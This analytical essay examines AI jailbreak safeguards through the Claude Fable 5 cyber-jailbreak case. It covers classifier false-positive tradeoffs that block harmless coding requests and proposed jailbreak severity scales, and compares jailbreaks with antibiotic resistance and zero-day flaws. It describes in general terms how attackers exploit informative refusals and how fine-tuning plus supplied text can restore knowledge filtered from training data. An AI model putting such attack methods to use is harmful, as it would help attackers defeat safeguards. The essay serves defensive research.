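Moussouris wrote in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic then trained a classifier that, it says, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris was therefore right that a fix would weaken the model for defenders, but her claim that no meaningful fix was possible was too strong, at least for the reported technique. She titled her July follow-up *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

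A hypothetical example shows how many more harmless requests a stricter classifier can block. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The developer strengthens the classifier so that it catches 99% of malicious requests instead of 95%, but it then also blocks 5% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests missed | 50 | 10 |
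| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Malicious share of all blocked requests | 8.7% | 1.9% |

The stronger classifier stops 40 more malicious requests and 39,960 more harmless ones, which is 999 harmless requests for each malicious one. In general, if b is the share of requests that are malicious, the number of extra harmless requests blocked for each extra malicious one is

(rise in false positive rate / rise in detection rate) × (1 − b) / b.

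Both rates rise by four percentage points here, so the first part equals 1 and the result depends only on how rare malicious requests are. If 100 in a million requests were malicious, the developer would block about 10,000 more harmless requests for each extra malicious one it stopped.

Whether blocking programmers is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request would do. Blocking a thousand of them for a moment is justified if it stops an attack on a hospital, but absurd if it only withholds a flaw that any free tool would find. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the requests in the Amazon report were much closer to the second case.

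The suspension took this tradeoff to its extreme by stopping every request, malicious or harmless. In the example, switching off the model instead of keeping the original classifier would stop the last 50 malicious requests but also another 989,010 harmless ones, or nearly 20,000 for each malicious one. That would be justified only if the average missed request did more harm than blocking that many harmless ones. The government did not have these figures, and officials who think one missed request could lead to a catastrophe may accept even that ratio.

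Anthropic sends each blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, so a false positive leaves a programmer with a weaker model's answer instead of none. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration as in the report. For code like the researchers' samples, the new classifier may therefore mostly change which model answers. It offers real protection only where Fable 5 could do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

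The 99% figure also does not show what happens in the other cases. Anthropic says the model may then give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of producing a useful answer, an attacker would need 69 attempts for an even chance of success. If the classifier instead missed the same few requests every time, an attacker who found one could keep reusing it. The figure applies to the technique as the Amazon report describes it and does not measure how well the classifier handles variations.

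Moussouris has seen cybersecurity rules fail in a similar way. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. According to Luta Security, Moussouris and other experts spent years renegotiating the text before they won exemptions for defensive work. A classifier has less information than those negotiators had, because it must use the conversation to distinguish users who are defending a system from those attacking it. Anthropic concedes that in high-risk work the difference depends on who is asking and with what authority. Verifying users' identities might therefore separate the two groups better than another change to the classifier.

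### A scale for the next dispute

In June, the government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it proposed four criteria: capability gain (how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. These closely resemble the Frontier Model Forum's four measures. Anthropic was drafting the criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

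In July Anthropic turned these four criteria into a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 to CJS-4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The scores on the criteria add up to a provisional level, which graders may raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as "Informational", the lowest level.

This rule would probably decide the Fable 5 case. The technique is now public, so it would get the full score for discoverability, and it worked on more than one flaw. But if less capable models can do everything it unlocked, the capability gain is zero and the other factors don't count. The rating would then depend on the comparison with other models, which only Anthropic has reported. Anthropic also wrote the draft after the incident, so the low rating it gives the incident is unsurprising. The rule itself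 makes sense, but this is a reason to have someone else run the comparison.

Moussouris's view complicates the rating. The draft lets graders raise a level when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch, which is close to how she describes code repair. It is unclear whether graders could still raise the level after the scoring has stopped at zero.

CNAS had proposed different criteria on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. It would rate how many kinds of request a jailbreak unlocks, how dangerous the results are and how many people can reproduce it. It would also rate depth, which Anthropic's draft doesn't score separately: whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or a task that the model carries out over many steps. More importantly, CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported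 jailbreak and its variants, then test them on models from across the industry. In June, such a process could have shown whether the code-repair technique worked on harder targets, so the answer would not have depended on Anthropic, which had the most to lose.

Anthropic has since opened a channel for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports, but researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the channel much more transparent than usual and want Anthropic to open a similar one for chemical and biological jailbreaks. Anthropic has also promised the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

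Tom's Hardware calls the Frontier Model Forum's later rating framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm whether Anthropic contributed to it. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Capability gain again limits the final rating, but developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual policies and security ratings.

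## Where the comparison with resistance genes fails

In the comparison with antibiotics, a safeguard stands for the drug and a jailbreak for the resistance gene, but it is less clear what stands for the bacterium. An attacker carries a technique much as a bacterium carries a gene, but the technique exploits a weakness in a model that the developer built. Some of the resulting differences have no practical effect, while others would mislead a developer who applied medical advice about antibiotics to AI.

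### An untried input cannot multiply

A resistance gene is a piece of DNA in a living cell. Biologists can extract it from soil, read its sequence and often recognise it because it resembles known genes. An untried input is only a possibility, and a tester can't tell whether it gets around the safeguards without running it. The surveys that revealed the resistome therefore have no close equivalent for jailbreaks. But a tester can still show that a route existed at release by finding one input that works on an unchanged copy of the system.

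Ordinary use of an antibiotic makes resistant bacteria more common, so health authorities ask doctors to prescribe sparingly. But ordinary use of a chatbot, such as asking for recipes, does not make untried jailbreaks more common. A developer who rationed harmless use would lose customers and gain almost no safety. People are more likely to discover a jailbreak only when they try to get around the safeguards, so the developer should try to limit those attempts.

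Once someone has found a jailbreak, it can spread faster than a resistance gene. A gene has to pass from cell to cell and travel with the bacteria, but anyone who reads a post can copy a prompt the same day.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

Mutations arise regardless of what a bacterium needs, but attackers choose each attempt in light of the last one. Suppose a combination lock has five dials with ten digits each, which gives 100,000 combinations. Someone who learns nothing from a failure needs about 50,000 tries on average. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right position, they can set one dial at a time and need at most 50 tries. A refusal that shows an attacker how close the attempt came gives similar but weaker feedback.

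Bacteria share some of this advantage. Natural selection keeps a partial success if it helps at once, which is how staphylococci became resistant step by step in weak dilutions of penicillin in 1942. An infection can also contain billions of bacteria, so a blind search can still be large. But unlike bacteria, people can deliberately take a step that brings no benefit until a later one.

A random sample of attacks is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled person will find, as FAR.AI's expert showed. The developer can also make refusals less informative, an option a doctor doesn't have, but honest users would then learn less about why the system blocked them. It is uncertain how much this would slow attackers. The UK testers who broke GPT-5.6's safeguards could see which classifier had caught them, and OpenAI doesn't report how long the same search would take without that information.

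### What resistance and jailbreaks cost

Resistance often puts a bacterium at a disadvantage when no drug is present, because building pumps or extra enzymes takes energy and may slow its growth. If resistant cells left 1% fewer descendants in each generation, their number relative to susceptible cells would fall a hundredfold in about 460 generations, since 0.99^460 is about 0.01. Doctors therefore sometimes hope that a drug will work again if it goes unused for a while, but it often doesn't, because later mutations can reduce the disadvantage.

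A jailbreak has no burden of this kind. A prompt written in 2023 stays the same whether or not anyone uses it. If a developer retired a classifier for two years and brought it back unchanged, every old jailbreak of that classifier would still work, so resting a safeguard does not restore its effectiveness.

A jailbreak burdens the person who uses it, who spends hours on it and may lose an account. Developers can increase this burden, for instance by checking identities, while doctors have little control over how much resistance burdens a bacterium. A jailbreak might also make the model work less well, but developers can't rely on that. The jailbreak that OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 hardly reduced the model's ability.

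### How fast a safeguard can change

The penicillin molecule is the same as it was in 1940. Chemists have made many related drugs, but a new drug usually needs years of trials before doctors can use it. By contrast, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Claude Fable 5 and restored the model 19 days after suspending it. Everyone who used the model through the company's servers got the new safeguard at once.

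A jailbreak that becomes public is therefore a shorter-lived problem than a resistance gene that has reached hospitals, provided the developer fixes the system. But changes to a product can also create ways around its safeguards, as Franco's tests of Fable 5.1 suggest.

This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public can download it. The developer can't change those copies, just as a manufacturer can't change a drug's molecule, so on this point the comparison with resistance genes fits open-weight models better than commercial chatbots.

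### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers can choose what a model learns from, a control nobody has over the genes the world's bacteria inherit. If a model has never learned how to do something harmful, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute that included Davies, tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons.

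They trained several models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed material on dual-use biology (research that can serve both medicine and weapons). Another AI model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on relevant subjects, and any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The stricter filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder filter did the same in that stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents and kept those it classified as safe. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

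The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests unrelated to biology.

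More importantly, the filtered models resisted fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller body of text. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and earlier defences generally failed within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with defences added after training.

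Circuit breaking, one of those later defences, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The defence soon stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not raise their scores on the biology test.

Developers normally add refusal training to a model that already has the dangerous capability. Filtering the training data acts before the model has learned anything, so if it works, the capability does not predate the safeguard. It also removes a condition of Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which applies only to behaviour that the model has some chance of producing. This difference from biology changes a practical conclusion more than any other, because developers can prevent some weaknesses instead of waiting for someone to find them.

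The protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good text to be harder to obtain than the steps are to run. The wider project that produced their test and its documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But once one person assembled and shared such a collection, this obstacle might disappear. The filter's key terms came from the documents that the researchers used in the attack, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer with a vaguer idea of the danger might filter less effectively.

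### When the prompt supplies what the filter removed

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once alone and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract gave the answer, which suggests that filtering and circuit breaking work well together. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

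Here the biological comparison becomes useful again. A susceptible bacterium can become resistant when it takes up a plasmid, and a filtered model can regain a capability when a user or a search tool supplies the missing facts. (The model loses the facts when the conversation ends, whereas a bacterium may pass the plasmid on.)

How much this failure matters depends on what the model adds to the text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. They wrote the questions to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, so the test shows that filtered models can answer questions from a text they are given, but not that they could combine many papers into a working plan, which would help an attacker more. A developer could also make use of this weakness by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and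 withholding it from everyone else.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. When other researchers filtered toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without knowing any particular fact. If they are right, filtering could do little about a technique like the one in the Fable 5 case. A model learns to find faults in code and to write code from much the same material, so a developer could not remove that material and still have a coding assistant.

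The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, were not trained to follow instructions as a chatbot is, and answered only multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained, but these experiments could not test that.

### Useful functions and harmless genes

Two lessons from biology still hold despite these objections. The first is that a feature with other uses can also serve as a defence. Alvarez-Ortega, Olivares and Martínez (2013), in *RND multidrug efflux pumps*, argue that bacteria probably didn't evolve their multidrug pumps in response to antibiotics, because the genes belong to the core genome and are millions of years old. According to *Bacterial Multidrug Efflux Pumps*, some of these pumps also carry signals between cells or help bacteria infect plants and animals. Similarly, developers want a language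 model to follow instructions for its own sake, and attackers exploit this. In both cases, it makes sense to find out what else a feature does before trying to remove it.

A resistance gene is also not dangerous just because it is present. In *What is a resistance gene?*, Martínez, Coque and Baquero (2015) responded to surveys that had found such genes almost everywhere. They proposed ranking the genes by how likely each is to enter bacteria that infect people, and by how that would affect treatment. In a reply to critics, republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, they add that a gene is more likely to spread if it sits on a mobile piece of DNA, such as a plasmid.

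Resistance to colistin, an antibiotic of last resort, shows why it matters whether a gene can move between bacteria. Biologists had known for decades that some bacteria are naturally resistant to the drug, but the genes responsible seldom moved and did little harm. Then a mobile gene, *mcr-1*, spread to seven disease-causing species in 31 countries, according to *An omics-based framework for assessing the health risk of antimicrobial resistance genes* (Zhang, Gaston and colleagues, 2021).

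Zhang and colleagues turned the idea of ranking by risk into a procedure and applied it to a database of 4,050 resistance genes. They could assess 2,579 of them, in three steps:

1. They checked whether a gene was at least 100 times more common in places that people affect, such as sewage works, than in undisturbed ones. For 1,816 genes it was not, and these got the lowest rank.
2. They checked whether the remaining 763 genes occurred on mobile DNA. Another 618 did not.
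3. They checked whether the last 145 were already in a group of bacteria notorious for hospital infections. They called the 122 that were "current threats" and the other 23 "future threats".

The 145 genes are 3.6% of the database, or 5.6% of the genes that the team could assess. Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,921 genomes of gut bacteria from healthy donors. They found resistance genes in 73% of the genomes, but high-risk genes in only 8.9%. A fair test supported the category of future threats, since genes that first appeared in disease-causing bacteria over the next two years came disproportionately from it.

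The procedure also wrongly gave its lowest rank to *vanA*, the vancomycin resistance gene that D'Costa's team found in permafrost. The gene is mobile and causes serious trouble in hospitals, but it failed the first step because it was not much more common around people than elsewhere. A fixed scale can therefore underrate a known danger, which is a reason to let experts overrule it. *Role played by the environment in the emergence and spread*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, criticises Martínez, Coque and Baquero's original scheme for drawing no distinctions among the genes in its highest class.

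Developers already rate the severity of jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker and how easily others can use them. They could usefully add Zhang and colleagues' distinction between current and future threats. A universal jailbreak needs a quick repair even if only official testers know about it, but if criminals already use it, the developer also needs to search past conversations for harm.

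### The comparison with undiscovered software flaws

Ways around safeguards can instead be compared to zero-day vulnerabilities in computer security. These are flaws in a program that its maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. Both can be present when a product is released, and people deliberately look for both.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws and the programs that exploit them. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more, and that severe flaws became known no sooner than minor ones.

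RAND also estimated that other people find about 5% of the flaws in a stockpile each year, and that they found about 40% over the study period, from 2002 to 2016, according to The Hill's *Government-held security vulnerabilities last for years*. The low yearly rate could mean that there are so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find.

If others rarely find the same flaw, a government that keeps it secret exposes the public to little extra risk. The agreements that stop jailbreak finders from publishing are based partly on a similar hope that others won't find the same jailbreaks. But jailbreakers tend to find the same easy routes, so the yearly rate of rediscovery is probably higher than one in 20. A capture–recapture test over a fixed period could measure this rate.

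Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, collected release dates for 700 versions of 38 popular programs and the dates on which exploitable flaws became public. The median time from release to the first flaw was 110 days, and in 62% of releases this was longer than the gap between the first flaw and the second. Ordinary bugs, by contrast, turn up fastest right after a release. Clark and colleagues call the quiet period before the first flaw a honeymoon and think that attackers need it to become familiar with the new version.

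Clark and colleagues also found that the first flaw in a version affected earlier versions in 77% of cases, so it had gone unreported for at least one whole version. Versions whose first flaw came from old code tended to have shorter honeymoons relative to the gap between the first and second flaws, which fits the idea that familiarity helps attackers. Some flaws were public before the new version came out. The paper puts the proportion at about 21%, but this is a share of all first flaws in its table and of inherited ones in its text. On the day Microsoft released Windows 7, for example, testers found that several viruses written for the much older Windows XP could infect it.

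### Which comparison fits the AI evidence

| Evidence about AI | Resistance genes | Software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers do much better than random attempts | Poor fit | Good fit |
| A developer can repair a hosted system within weeks | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Models from one pretraining run share most weaknesses | Partial fit | Good fit |
| Separately trained models also share many weaknesses | Partial fit | Poor fit |
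| An ability that honest users need also serves attackers | Good fit | Partial fit |
| First jailbreaks often come within days of release | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| The same prompt may fail nine times and then work | Poor fit | Poor fit |

The comparison with software flaws predicts more of this evidence, mainly because people search for software flaws and makers repair them. Clark and colleagues' check on earlier versions, which is also a kind of back-test, suggests that a developer who builds a new model on an old pretraining run should expect it to inherit most of that run's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues' experiment with small models suggests the same.

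But Chang and colleagues also found many shared weaknesses in models with no training text or pretraining run in common. Two programs with no code in common would rarely have the same exploitable flaw. The comparison with biology fits slightly better here, because one pump can protect a bacterium against several unrelated drugs. It also better explains why the weakness exists. A typical software flaw is a mistake that the maker can correct without losing anything, whereas many jailbreaks exploit something the developer wants to keep.

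Neither comparison predicts how soon jailbreaks appear. Resistant staphylococci took several years to go from rare to common at Hammersmith Hospital, and new software typically went 110 days without a public flaw, but at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since getting a chatbot to give instructions for a petrol bomb counts as a jailbreak but would not count as a serious software flaw. Familiarity may explain much of the rest. Attackers have to study a new program before breaking it, but every chatbot accepts ordinary language, so an experienced jailbreaker can start at once. This extends Clark and colleagues' explanation to a case they did not study. It would also explain why a separate classifier, which is less familiar, can take much longer to defeat.

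AI safeguards are also harder to repair precisely than most software. A programmer can often state exactly what a program must never do, such as read memory that belongs to another program, and then check that a repair prevents it. Nobody can write an equally exact rule for harmful help, which often depends on who is asking. A repair to a safeguard therefore tends to block some honest users, as Anthropic's new classifier did, while most software repairs don't inconvenience them. Antibiotics also kill harmless bacteria along with dangerous ones, but a doctor can have the bacteria identified in a laboratory before choosing the drug, while a classifier often has only the conversation to judge by.
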